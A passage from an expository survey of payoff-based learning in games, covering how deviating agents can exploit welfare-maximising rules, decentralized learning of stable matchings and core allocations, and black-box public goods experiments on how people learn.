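A deviating agent may also be pursuing its own interests. The turbines in a farm might belong to different companies, for example, each paid for its own output. Shah and Marden first considered an agent that follows the two-mood rule but changes how readily it becomes content. They give each agent a weight b, at most 1, and have it accept a payoff with probability

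ε^(b(1−u)).

A higher b makes an agent less willing to accept anything but a high payoff. If everyone else uses b and the deviant uses b′, the stochastically stable profiles are those with the highest value of

(sum of the others' payoffs) + (b′/b) × (deviant's payoff).

The deviating turbine's payoff therefore counts for more only because the turbine becomes content less readily. Changing how often it experiments makes no difference, as long as its c is still at least N.

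Suppose the second agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses b = 1/2 and the first switches from 1/2 to 1, so that the first agent's payoff counts double. When both play A, the weighted sum is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. When the first plays B and the second plays A, it is 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The agents therefore settle on B for the first and A for the second, and the first agent's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Any weight more than 5/3 times the other agent's would produce the same change.

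A designer could prevent this deviation by setting everyone's b to its maximum of 1, but Shah and Marden found another rule for the deviant that this setting does not block. The deviant never experiments while content, but it may become discontent even when nothing has changed. At a benchmark payoff of u, it becomes discontent with probability ε^Φ(u), where Φ rises with u, so it stays content longest when its payoff is high. When it is discontent or its payoff has changed, it accepts the new payoff with probability ε^Ψ(u), where Ψ falls with u.

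Let u* be the deviant's highest possible payoff and Δ the smallest difference between any two of its payoffs. If all the other agents follow the two-mood rule, every stochastically stable profile gives the deviant u*, provided that Φ stays between 0 and N, Ψ stays between 0 and 1, and

Φ(u*) − Ψ(u*) > N − 1 and Φ(u* − Δ) − Ψ(u* − Δ) < 0.

The first condition makes the deviant's favourite profiles more stable than general discontent, and the second makes all other profiles less stable than discontent. In Shah and Marden's Prisoner's Dilemma example, the two differences are about 1.19 and −0.19, so the only stable profile gives the deviant 0.8 and the other agent 0.

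The deviant has to know something about its own payoffs in advance to choose such functions, and it may also have to accept long searches. In this example, the tree for its favourite profile beats the tree for general discontent by only 0.19. At ε = 1%, ignoring constant factors, the agents are therefore at that profile only about 2.4 times as often as they are both discontent. A smaller ε would raise this ratio but lengthen the searches, which is the same trade-off between accuracy and speed that cooperating agents face.

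### Some agent can always gain by deviating

Both deviations exploit features of the two-mood rule, but other welfare-maximising rules can also give agents a reason to deviate. Shah and Marden proved that for every payoff-based rule that maximises welfare in all interdependent games, there is a game in which some agent does better by switching to a different payoff-based rule.

The proof lets the deviant keep the rule and change only the numbers it feeds into it. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have such a rule. The first agent relabels its payoffs before using them:

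| Actual payoff | Payoff it feeds into the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 |

The agents now behave exactly as if both were following the rule honestly in a game where the first agent's payoffs were those in the right-hand column. That game is also interdependent, because the relabelling never makes two different payoffs equal. The rule therefore leads them to the profile with the highest welfare in the relabelled game.

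When both agents play A, the relabelled welfare is 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52. It is 0.21 when both play B and 0.8 when only the second plays B. When only the first plays B, it is 0.9 + 0 = 0.9, the highest of the four. The agents settle on this outcome, and the first agent's actual payoff is 0.8. If the first agent had been honest, the rule would have led both agents to play A, and the first agent would have earned 0.5.

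This works for any rule with the stated guarantee, but in some games no agent can gain by deviating. For example, if one profile gives every agent its highest payoff, no agent can gain by moving the others away from it.

Shah and Marden suggest that robustness may require communication or coordination, since payoff-based agents can't detect a deviating agent. Communication would help with a stuck turbine. In the three-agent example, the second agent could tell the first that it would earn 0.9 if the first played A, and the first would then know which game it was in.

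Communication would help less against agents that relabel their payoffs. Some rules maximise welfare with very little communication, such as the one in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025). In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026), seven agents that exchange information over a network can aim for either the best equilibrium or the highest welfare. But if an agent's messages depend on payoffs that only it can see, it can relabel those payoffs before deciding what to send. The others would again behave as if they were in the relabelled game, and the same proof would apply. Letting them watch the deviant's actions wouldn't help either, because an honest agent with the relabelled payoffs would act the same way.

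To remove the incentive, somebody has to verify the payoffs or change them. A wind farm's operator can do both by metering each turbine and paying the owners according to the farm's total output. Firms and workers learning whom to match with can also be exploited, but a job's value to a worker is much harder to measure.

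## Firms and workers: reaching stable matches

A worker and a firm must both agree to a match, so Nash equilibrium is too weak a standard for a labour market. For example, if no worker applies anywhere and no firm would accept an application, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, yet nearly everyone would be better off with a partner. Economists therefore ask whether a firm and a worker could gain by changing their choices together.

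### Two kinds of stable outcome

In some markets, firms and workers can rank one another but cannot negotiate wages, for example because a public pay scale fixes them. Suppose each firm hires one worker. A blocking pair is a firm and a worker who both prefer each other to their current situation, and a matching is stable if it has no blocking pair. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists. Their procedure, deferred acceptance, finds one when everyone knows their own preferences. Workers apply to their favourite firms, each firm holds on to its best applicant so far and rejects the rest, and rejected workers apply to their next choices.

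In other markets, a firm and a worker can negotiate a wage. The value of their match is the most the firm would pay minus the least the worker would accept, and the wage divides this surplus between them. Take two firms and two workers, with these match values per hour:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | $10 | $6 |
| **Firm 2** | $5 | $8 |

An outcome is in the core if the matching has the highest possible total value and no firm and worker could both earn more by leaving their partners for each other. In symbols, the payoffs u must satisfy

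u_i + u_j ≥ v_ij

for every firm i and worker j, where v_ij is the value of their match. Matched partners share exactly v_ij, and nobody earns less than zero.

The best matching here pairs firm 1 with worker 1 and firm 2 with worker 2, for a total of $18, compared with $11 if they swap partners. If firm 1 keeps x of its $10 and firm 2 keeps y of its $8, the core consists of all divisions with x − 5 ≤ y ≤ x + 2. For example, x = 2 and y = 6 is not in the core, because firm 1 and worker 2 would each earn $2 but could share $6 by working together.

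### Raising and lowering demands

In *Evolutionary dynamics and equitable core selection in assignment games*, Nax and Pradelski (2012) showed how firms and workers can reach the core without knowing one another's valuations. Each agent has an aspiration level, the lowest payoff it will accept. In each period, a randomly chosen agent meets someone from the other side of the market, and both bid. A bid must give the bidder at least its aspiration level, but the bidder may ask for more. Matched agents try to improve their terms this way.

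If a firm and a worker who meet can both gain, they match at a wage between their two bids, and their new payoffs become their aspiration levels. Any former partners become single but keep their old aspirations. Two single agents also match if their aspirations add up to exactly the match value. If the meeting fails, nothing changes for a matched agent, while a single agent that was looking for a partner may lower its aspiration by one step.

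The table shows one possible path in the example, with steps of 50 cents. At first, Firm 1 employs worker 2, and the other two are single.

| Event | Firm 1 | Worker 1 | Firm 2 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting aspirations | $4.00 | $8.00 | $7.00 | $2.00 |
| Worker 1 fails to find a job five times | $4.00 | $5.50 | $7.00 | $2.00 |
| Firm 1 replaces worker 2 with worker 1 | $4.50 | $5.50 | $7.00 | $2.00 |
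| Firm 2 fails to hire twice | $4.50 | $5.50 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| Firm 2 hires worker 2 | $4.50 | $5.50 | $6.00 | $2.00 |

The last row is in the core, and no further meeting can change it. Nax and Pradelski proved that, from any starting point, this process reaches the core in finite time with probability one and then stays there.

The hard case in the proof is a market where no meeting would be profitable but some firm is still single and wants a positive payoff. If the firm lowers its aspiration by one step, it may be able to hire a worker away from a rival by offering her that step. The rival is now single and can do the same to another firm. Such a chain may reach a single worker, which adds a matched pair, or a firm whose aspiration is already zero. Otherwise, all the firms that these chains can reach lower their aspirations by one step, and the workers raise theirs by the same amount.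 The chains include one more firm than workers, so the total of all aspirations falls. These moves always have some chance of occurring without anyone planning them, and they can't go on forever.

When they end, every agent with a positive aspiration has a partner, so the aspirations add up to the value of the current matching. The aspirations of every possible pair also add up to at least the value of that pair's match, so no other matching can be worth more in total.

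The rule requires little of its agents, but a worker must know how much she would like a job before she has tried it. Otherwise, she couldn't name the lowest wage she would accept.

### Why small shocks favour equitable divisions

The core can contain very unequal divisions. In the last row of the table, firm 1 earns $4.50 and could earn $4 by hiring worker 2 at her current payoff. Firm 1's slack, the amount it could lose before its next-best option became as good, is therefore 50 cents. Worker 2 has the same slack, while firm 2 and worker 1 each have slack of more than $5.

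Nax and Pradelski add shocks that make a matched agent's payoff higher or lower than agreed. A shock of k steps has a probability of order ε^k. To upset the outcome above, the combined payoff of firm 1 and worker 2 has to fall from $6.50 to below $6, which takes shocks of two steps in total. Other divisions are much harder to upset. The largest slack that the core can guarantee to every agent in this market is $3.50, and with 50-cent steps exactly three divisions provide it:

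| Firm 1 | Worker 1 | Firm 2 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| $5.50 | $4.50 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| $6.00 | $4.00 | $4.50 | $3.50 |

Upsetting any of these divisions takes shocks of eight steps. They form the least core, the part of the core where the agent with the least slack has as much slack as possible. Nax and Pradelski proved that every stochastically stable outcome lies in the least core. After the most likely shocks, any other core division can move one step closer to the least core without further shocks. Equitable divisions prevail because they last longer, even though no agent cares about fairness.

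The theorem doesn't determine which of the three divisions are stochastically stable. Nax and Pradelski show that all of the least core is stochastically stable under extra conditions, including that every firm has some worker with whom it could create no surplus. The example doesn't meet this condition.

An equitable split can also be very unequal. Nax and Pradelski apply their result to a housing market with three sellers and three buyers. One pair has a surplus of $6,000, and the least core gives about $5,667 to the seller and $333 to the buyer. In another pair, the seller gets only $333 out of $2,000. Slack is measured against an agent's alternatives, so an agent with poor alternatives can end up with very little.

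### Reaching the core quickly

A guarantee of reaching the core in finite time is of little use if the time grows exponentially with the market. Pradelski (2014), in *Decentralized Dynamics and Fast Convergence in the Assignment Game*, proved that a modified process with N firms and N workers reaches the core in an expected number of rounds of order

N³ × max(N, w/δ),

where w is the highest match value and δ is the size of a step. In a large market, doubling the number of agents multiplies this bound by 16.

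The process needs two changes. An active agent now searches the whole other side of the market for a possible partner instead of meeting one person at random. Everyone also responds to a shared "market sentiment", like news of a boom or a recession. When the sentiment is against workers, a worker with no equally good alternative may have to accept one step less than her aspiration, and firms make the concessions when it is against them. The sentiment must switch sides after a number of rounds proportional to N². The match values must also avoid certain coincidences, such as two ways of pairing the same four agents having the same total value.

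Pradelski shows with an example why the sentiment has to alternate. A firm and a worker who should be matched jointly demand slightly too much, but neither will lower its demand while it has an equally good alternative. One side loses all its alternatives only if many other pairs happen to shift the division of their surpluses in the same direction at once. If both sides are always under pressure, each pair's division moves back and forth at random, and the wait for this coincidence grows exponentially with the number of pairs. A lasting boom or recession pushes all the divisions the same way, which coordinates the agents even though they don't know one another's valuations.

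Leshno and Pradelski (2021), in *The importance of memory for price discovery in decentralized markets*, asked whether agents could converge quickly without such a signal, and proved that in general they can't if their decisions depend only on current payoffs. In their example, every match is worth 10 and there are slightly more firms than workers, so competition should give workers almost all of it. But once most workers earn this much, a randomly chosen agent is likely to be a firm that pays the full wage. It can replace its worker with someone who is still underpaid, and the worker who loses her job doesn't remember what she used to earn.

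When more than five sixths of the workers earn the correct wage, the next change in the number who do is a decrease with probability above 5/8. With 600 workers, going from 500 correct wages to 600 would therefore take more than 10^22 changes on average.

Leshno and Pradelski's solution is to let single agents remember their last payoff and gradually lower their demands from that level, as in Nax and Pradelski's rule. In each round, a randomly chosen agent auctions a match with itself, and the highest bidder wins at a price set by the second-highest bid. If workers are interchangeable to firms and jobs are interchangeable to workers, the expected convergence time is polynomial in the number of agents, but the bound also contains the factor e^(α/δ), where α is the highest match value and δ is the step size. If α is $10 and δ is 50 cents, this factor is almost 500 million.

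They also simulated markets with 4 to 48 workers, including many where the value of a match depended on who was in it. The time to reach a stable match typically grew like the number of workers raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.9. This suggests the rule is fast in ordinary markets, but they have no proof for markets where a match's value depends on who is in it.

### When workers and firms don't know what they like

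On a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers and employers often learn about each other only when a worker does a job. *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2025) studies such markets with fixed terms, so that agents can only choose partners. In each round, every worker applies to at most one firm, and every firm accepts at most one of its applicants. Matched agents then receive a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends only on their partner, and unmatched agents receive 0. No agent is indifferent between two partners.

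The workers follow a version of Young's trial-and-error rule with the same four moods:

- A content worker usually applies to her benchmark firm. With probability ε she applies to a random firm, and with probability ε² she applies nowhere.
- If a new firm gives her a higher payoff, she applies there again in the next round. She adopts it as her benchmark only if she gets the same payoff twice.
- If she does worse than usual at her benchmark firm twice in a row, she becomes discontent and gives up that benchmark. She then usually stays out of the market and applies to a random firm with probability ε per round.

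Firms never start an experiment. A content firm remembers who applied in the last round and tries out any newcomer once. If the newcomer is better than its usual worker and applies again, the firm keeps her. Otherwise, it goes back to its usual worker if she is still applying.

Shah and colleagues proved that for any δ above zero, if ε is small enough, the matching is stable with probability greater than 1 − δ at every sufficiently late date. An unstable matching has a blocking pair, so a single experiment can upset it. The worker applies to the firm, both are better off, and both repeat the match. If a worker tries a new firm in a stable matching, at least one of the two is worse off and goes back to its old partner. Leaving a stable matching therefore has a resistance of at least 2. Alvin Roth and John Vande Vate showed in 1990 that any unstable matching can be made stable by matching some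 sequence of blocking pairs one after another.

Unlike Young's theorem, this one doesn't require the game to be interdependent. Blocking pairs already provide a path to stability, so an agent doesn't have to make distant agents discontent. But the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. With 50 firms and ε = 1%, a worker needs 5,000 rounds on average just to try one particular firm. Shah and colleagues present the rule as evidence of how little information agents need and make no claims about its practical use.

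### How firms can steer the outcome

A market can have several stable matchings that favour different sides. In this example, the worker's payoff comes first:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker 1** | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| **Worker 2** | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.6 |

Both workers get their first choice if each joins the firm with her own number, and both firms get theirs if the workers swap. Both matchings are stable, because any new pair would include somebody who is worse off. Deferred acceptance with workers applying would produce the workers' preferred matching.

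Shah and colleagues proved that firms can reverse this advantage by becoming choosier, if they know that workers follow the trial-and-error rule and know the value of ε. A firm that already has a worker responds to a better applicant worth u with probability ε^G(u), and a firm with a vacancy responds with probability ε^F(u). Both F and G fall as u rises, with F always above 1/2 and G always below it. With F(u) = 0.95 − 0.4u, G(u) = 0.45 − 0.4u and ε = 1%, a firm with a worker responds to a better applicant worth 0.9 about 66% of the time, and a firm with a vacancy responds to an applicant worth 0.6 about 4% of the time.

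Suppose the workers have their favourite matching, and worker 1 and firm 1 separate. Firm 1 would now probably ignore her if she applied again, but firm 2 would gain by replacing worker 2 with her, so she is more likely to end up there. Worker 2 can then join firm 1, which gives both firms their first choice. If a pair separates in this new matching, the other firm rejects the worker who is looking for a job because it already has its favourite, and she eventually returns to her old firm. As ε goes to zero, the agents spend almost all their time in the stable matching that is best for every firm.

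This deviation differs from the one in Shah and Marden's general result, where a single agent gains by abandoning a welfare-maximising rule. Here all the firms switch rules together, and the outcome is still stable. The firms would gain nothing by switching in a market with only one stable matching.

### Limiting the losses along the way

Trial-and-error rules guarantee a good outcome eventually but give little indication of how much the agents lose in the meantime. Researchers who treat matching as a bandit problem try to limit these losses, usually assuming that payoffs are noisy. *Decentralized and Uncoordinated Learning of Stable Matchings* (Etesami and Srikant, 2024) counts the rounds in which applications fail to form the stable matching. *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2026) counts the rounds in which the matching differs from the stable matching that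 is best for the workers, in a market that workers may enter or leave. The table compares the rules' assumptions, where T is the number of rounds.

| Rule | Who learns their preferences | Payoffs | What the agents need | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Both sides | Exact | A small enough ε | Stable most of the time, no speed given |
| Etesami and Srikant, scores | Workers | Noisy | A hierarchical market, T, and a lower bound on payoff gaps | Losses grow like a power of log T |
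| Etesami and Srikant, episodes | Workers | Noisy | Long enough episodes, few enough experiments | Stable most of the time, no speed given |
| Chen and colleagues | Both sides | Noisy | The number of firms, a shared protocol | After the last change, losses grow like log T |

Earlier bandit methods often depended on more coordination. Chen and colleagues list methods in which agents see everyone's matches, explore in common phases, have assigned numbers, or apply to the same firm to send a signal. Without coordination, a rejection is hard to interpret. Etesami and Srikant point out that a worker may lose a job to another worker who applied by mistake and will never apply there again.

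In Etesami and Srikant's method, each worker keeps a score for every firm, and workers don't need to synchronise anything. In round t, a worker applies to a firm with probability proportional to exp(score/√t), apart from a small and shrinking share of random applications. If the firm accepts her, she divides her payoff by the probability with which she applied and adds the result to the firm's score. For example, a payoff of 0.6 from a firm she chose with probability 10% adds 6, which makes up for how rarely she tries that firm. A rejection adds nothing, so a high score means that the job is good and she can usually get it.

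They analyse this rule in hierarchical markets, where the agents can be numbered so that worker k and firm k prefer each other to anyone with a higher number. Worker 1 can always get firm 1, so she learns to apply there. She then stops getting in the way of worker 2, who learns to apply to firm 2, and so on down the list. With n workers and n firms, the expected number of lost rounds is of order

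(n³/c^(n+2)) log T + (n²/c) log³ T,

ignoring factors of log log T. Here c is at most one eighth of the smallest difference between a worker's payoffs from two firms. For ten pairs and a smallest difference of 0.1, the factor in front of log T is about 7 × 10^25. Etesami and Srikant believe that this exponential growth in n is unavoidable for their rule, but leave open whether another uncoordinated rule could avoid it.

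For general markets, they adapt the rule that Marden, Young and colleagues designed for noisy payoffs, and call its long averaging phases episodes. This works because matching is a weakly acyclic game when firms know their preferences. Convergence may be slow, since even workers who know their preferences can need exponentially many rounds to reach a stable match if they respond to blocking pairs without coordination.

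Agents can sometimes stop exploring before they have complete rankings. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 method that looks for a super-stable matching, which would be stable however the unresolved comparisons turned out. For example, if a worker is already matched with her favourite firm, it doesn't matter which of two worse firms she would prefer. However, a market with incomplete rankings may not have a super-stable matching.

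### When workers come and go

When a worker leaves the market, the remaining workers can be in the wrong jobs without noticing. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Ann and Bea both prefer firm A to firm B. Firm A prefers Ann and firm B prefers Bea, so Ann works at A and Bea at B. If Ann leaves, Bea should move to A, but her results at B don't change, so she has to apply to A to find out that Ann has left. If Ann is still there and the agents know their preferences, firm A rejects Bea and the matching is wrong for that round.

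In Chen and colleagues' method, workers alternate between running deferred acceptance and repeating the matching it produced. Each repeating phase can last more than twice as long as the time between the worker's last two results, so interruptions become rarer. With K firms, T rounds and known preferences, the number of wrong rounds is of order t* + K² log T, where t* is the time of the last arrival or departure. The workers don't need to know t* or T. The best earlier bound grew like T^(1−1/K), apart from logarithmic factors. For ten firms and a million rounds, T^(1−1/K) is about 250,000 and K² log T is about 1,400. These figures leave out constants, so they compare only how the bounds grow.

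The workers have no common clock and can't talk to one another, but they do share a signalling device. All of them know that firm 0 serves as a meeting point. They keep applying there between phases, and its acceptances and rejections tell them when to start the next run of deferred acceptance. When both sides must also learn their preferences from noisy payoffs, the firms have to follow the protocol as well and sometimes accept workers just to learn about them. The expected number of wrong rounds is then of order

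t* + K⁴ log T / Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest difference between any agent's average payoffs from two partners.

Some of these losses are unavoidable. Chen and colleagues proved that any protocol that recovers from the last change within a time proportional to t* must make errors that grow at least like log T, even in a market where nobody leaves. Workers can check less often if they accept slower recovery. If recovery may take on the order of t*² rounds, the errors need only grow like log log T. However, a departure after 1,000 rounds could then leave workers in the wrong jobs for about a million more rounds.

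## People in a black box: laboratory tests of payoff-based learning

The theorems about turbines, radio devices and job seekers assume that every agent follows a particular rule. To test whether people learn in a similar way, experimenters need subjects who see only their own payoffs, whereas those in the coordination experiments described earlier knew what game they were playing. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) reports such an experiment. Some of the predictions it tested come from the trial-and-error rule of Young, a co-author.

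### The experiment

Their subjects played a public goods game, a standard laboratory test of cooperation. In each round, four players receive 40 coins each and decide how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by M and divides it equally among the four, so a player who contributes c coins earns

40 − c + (M/4) × (total contributions).

M was either 1.6 or 6.4. When M is 1.6, a player gets back 0.4 of every coin she contributes, so she loses 0.6 whatever the others do. In equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone earns 40, although everyone would earn 64 if they all contributed everything, so the game is a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma. When M is 6.4, a player gets back 1.6 for every coin she contributes, so in equilibrium everyone contributes everything and earns 256.

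The 236 subjects came in sessions of 12 or 16, and a computer put them into new random groups of four every round. Each person played both versions for 20 rounds in a black box and another 20 with more information. The instructions for the black box said that it turned coins put in into coins paid out, using a mathematical function with a random component. They did not mention other players, whose contributions were the random component. After each black-box round, subjects saw only their own payoff. In the "standard" treatment, they knew the rules and saw their groupmates' contributions, and in the "enhanced" treatment they also saw their groupmates' payoffs.

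The table shows how the 124 people who started with the black box changed their contributions. All the differences between the two columns are statistically significant.

| | After a fall in payoff | After a steady or higher payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change | 11.4 coins | 9.2 coins |
| Standard deviation of changes | 15.6 coins | 13.6 coins |
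| Returned to the old contribution after trying a new one | 21% | 8% |
| Average next change after raising the contribution | −6.5 coins | −1.6 coins |
| Average next change after lowering it | +5.5 coins | +2.5 coins |

People searched more often and more widely after their payoff fell, even when the fall was not their own doing. Someone who had contributed the same amount twice was 13% more likely to change her contribution if other people's choices had lowered her payoff the second time than if they had raised it. Agents following Young's rule also search after this kind of passive error.

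However, people did not usually keep moving their contributions in a direction that had been successful. After an increase that raised their payoff, their next change was a small decrease on average. After an increase that didn't, the average decrease was four times as large. Some reversal is unavoidable because contributions must lie between 0 and 40. Even someone who picked numbers at random would usually lower their contribution after a large increase.

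### How quickly people approached equilibrium

When M was 1.6, contributions started out almost random and gradually fell towards zero. Burton-Chellew and West (2022) report in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* that average contributions fell from 40–50% of the budget to about 15% in the final round, both in the black box and in the standard game. When M was 6.4, contributions diverged as some people learned to contribute everything and others did not. Progress was especially slow in the black box.

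A player loses 0.6 per coin she contributes in the first version and gains 0.6 in the second. Each coin from a groupmate adds 0.4 to her payoff in the first version and 1.6 in the second, so other people's choices obscure the effect of her own much more when M is 6.4. Nax and colleagues suggest that this variation in payoffs slowed learning.

Most of the search patterns persisted when people knew the rules and saw what others did, even though they could then have worked out the best contribution before the first round. They changed their contributions less often overall than in the black box, but still more often after a fall in payoff. After controlling for other factors, their changes were 1.4 coins larger after a fall than after a steady or higher payoff, compared with 2.3 coins larger in the black box. People still turned back less after an increase that paid off, but whether a decrease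 had paid off no longer made a significant difference.

### How close people are to the theoretical rules

Young's rule correctly predicts that people search more after a loss and are more likely to return to their old choice after a failed experiment. It does not predict that they search more widely after a loss, because its agents choose at random both when they experiment and when they are discontent. That prediction comes from a model of bees, which look for nectar nearby while the supply is steady and fly far away when it drops.

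The sizes of these effects are far from what the theory predicts. A content agent under Young's rule almost always repeats its action, while people changed their contributions two thirds of the time even after a steady or higher payoff. After a failed experiment, the agent always returns to its old action, but people did so only 21% of the time. The random groups may partly explain this, because they made payoffs vary even for someone who never changed her contribution. Young's agents would also have spent much of their time discontent under these conditions. Still, his theorem holds only when experiments are rare, and these people experimented very often.

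The experiment did not test several important parts of the rules. Nax and colleagues compared each payoff with the previous round's, so we don't know whether people remember an older benchmark or wait for a second bad round before they start searching. We also don't know whether discontent people settle more readily for a higher payoff, as Pradelski and Young's rule requires. The game also has a single best contribution that doesn't depend on what others do, so even very simple learning rules would lead to equilibrium. Nax and colleagues leave open whether people search the same way in other kinds of games.

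### Two explanations for falling contributions

Contributions fall in nearly every repeated public goods game where the equilibrium is to give nothing. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) describes the two main explanations. The learning hypothesis is that people are mostly self-interested but need time to find out how the game works. The conditional cooperation hypothesis is that many people are willing to contribute if others do too. They start out expecting others to contribute, then give less after meeting free riders.

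Both explanations predict a gradual decline, so an average that falls over time can't decide between them. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared how fast contributions fell in different games instead. They reasoned that people should learn faster when their own contribution has a larger effect on their payoff relative to the effect of everyone else's. They measured a player's influence by

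i = |1 − m| / (|1 − m| + m(N − 1)),

where N is the group size and m is what a player gets back for each coin she contributes. If each player has a budget of one coin, |1 − m| is the most she can gain or lose through her own contribution, and m(N − 1) is the most that her groupmates can add to her payoff. In the experiment by Nax and colleagues, influence was 33% when M was 1.6 and 11% when it was 6.4, which fits the slower learning in the second case.

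Burton-Chellew and West tested how influence affects learning alone by having 216 new subjects play black-box games with different group sizes and returns. They later repeated the experiment with computerised groupmates that contributed at random, and had some subjects play 40 rounds instead of 16. The table shows average contributions in the final round as a share of the budget.

| Group size | Return per coin | Influence | Human groupmates, 16 rounds | Computers, 16 rounds | Computers, 40 rounds |
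|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 15% | 24% | – |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 51% | 47% | 31% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | 52% | 49% | 27% |

With high influence, contributions fell quickly. With low influence, people seemed to have learned nothing after 16 rounds, but the longer games show that they were learning slowly. To illustrate the difference in influence, suppose a player in a group of three contributes 10 more coins. If the return is 0.4, she loses 6 coins, and a groupmate would have to contribute 15 more to offset the loss. If the return is 0.8, she loses only 2 coins, and a groupmate would have to contribute only 2.5 more.

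### What 237 games show

Burton-Chellew and West then collected results from 237 published games with 17,940 participants, in groups of 2 to 100. On average, people started by contributing 49% of their budget, and contributions fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. The decline was significantly faster in games where players had more influence, after controlling for factors such as the number of rounds, the feedback players received and whether groups stayed together.

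A second measure, the correlation between a player's contributions and her payoffs, predicted the speed of decline even better. To calculate it for each combination of group size and return, the researchers simulated a player who tried 11 contribution levels while her groupmates chose at random. The stronger the correlation, the faster real players' contributions fell. Influence made little difference in the 27 games where players could see one another's contributions and payoffs, as expected if people can also learn by comparing themselves with others.

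The researchers also looked at 10 games in which contributing everything was best for each player as well as for the group. People started by contributing only 66%, which is hard to explain by altruism, and contributions rose faster when players had more influence.

None of the models based on social motives fitted the 237 games as well as the learning model did. If people only want to match what others contribute, group size and return should not affect how fast contributions decline. If they care about the total benefit to others, contributions should fall more slowly in larger groups and when returns are higher. But the learning hypothesis predicts both patterns too, so the two explanations can be compared only by how well their formulas fit. Burton-Chellew and West used statistical scores that rank the models but do not show how much of the variation each explains. They also assumed that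 the mix of conditional cooperators and free riders was the same in every kind of game. The black-box experiments are stronger evidence that influence affects learning, because people who don't know about their groupmates can't be trying to help them.

### The black box as a control treatment

Burton-Chellew and West propose the black box as a control treatment for social motives. If contributions fall just as fast when people don't know that anyone else is involved, experimenters should not assume that disappointment with others causes the decline in the standard game. The treatment seems to hide the social side of the game well, since at most 5 of the 216 subjects described their experiment in terms that could be read as social. More than half thought it was about risk, gambling or investing.

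The black box shows what people would do if they didn't understand the game, but people who have read the rules of a public goods game may understand it. Two groups can also contribute the same amount on average for different reasons. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2012) made a similar comparison and reached a different conclusion. It found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions usually attributed to conditional cooperators, and that confusion and learning did not fully explain the decline in contributions.

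Subjects in a black box also affect one another's payoffs, so each person's learning changes what the others can learn. Some reviewers may object that subjects don't know they are affecting other people's earnings. Computerised groupmates remove both problems, and Burton-Chellew and West found no significant difference in how fast people learned with computerised and human groupmates. But the instructions in the original experiment said that the function would never change, even though the payouts drifted as other players learned. Someone who believes this may search differently from a commuter who knows that other drivers are learning too.

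Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, gave 616 participants the standard instructions instead of a black box and varied only what they saw after each of nine rounds. Each person stayed in the same group of four, and M was 1.6.

| Feedback after each round | Fall in contributions per round, in percentage points |
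|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Groupmates' contributions | 1.9 |
| Own payoff | 3.6 |
| Both | 3.4 |

Showing people their own payoff as well as their groupmates' contributions increased the decline in contributions from 1.9 to 3.4 points per round. People who understand the game can work out their payoff from those contributions, so the faster decline is good evidence that people were learning from payoffs. But contributions also fell when people saw no payoffs, which learning from payoffs can't explain. Seeing groupmates' contributions did not make the decline significantly faster than seeing nothing, so conditional cooperation may not be the reason either. Some people may have thought again about the game or reread the instructions.

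### Do people understand the game?

Before the main game, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had everyone play one round with computerised groupmates. Contributing could not benefit anybody, yet 82% contributed something. After the main game, only 25% knew that a player's most profitable contribution doesn't depend on what others contribute.

Defenders of conditional cooperation have tried to remove such confusion and see whether people still cooperate. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told about half of their 93 participants that contributing nothing would maximise their own income, and explained why. This group still contributed 37% of their budget over ten rounds, not significantly less than the 46% contributed by people with the standard instructions. About two thirds of the informed group were conditional cooperators, based on what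 they said they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. The experiment shows that many people contribute even after reading that it will cost them money. But it was too small to rule out a moderate effect of confusion, because without further statistical controls it could reliably detect only differences of about 17% of the budget or more.

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required participants to answer a quiz about the game's incentives correctly before playing. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, a difference that confusion alone would not explain. They also contributed when playing with computers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms were the main reason.

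Critics doubted that the quiz had removed the confusion. Wang and colleagues had asked participants how much to contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others contributed a total of 30 units, and by this measure no more than 4% misunderstood the game. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that 74% of participants in one of the two studies wrongly answered another question, whether the best contribution depends on what others contribute. Some may have believed that their own choice could influence the others in the same round. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) adds that the study had no comparison group with fewer quiz questions, so it can't show that the quiz reduced confusion. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*,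 Wang and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

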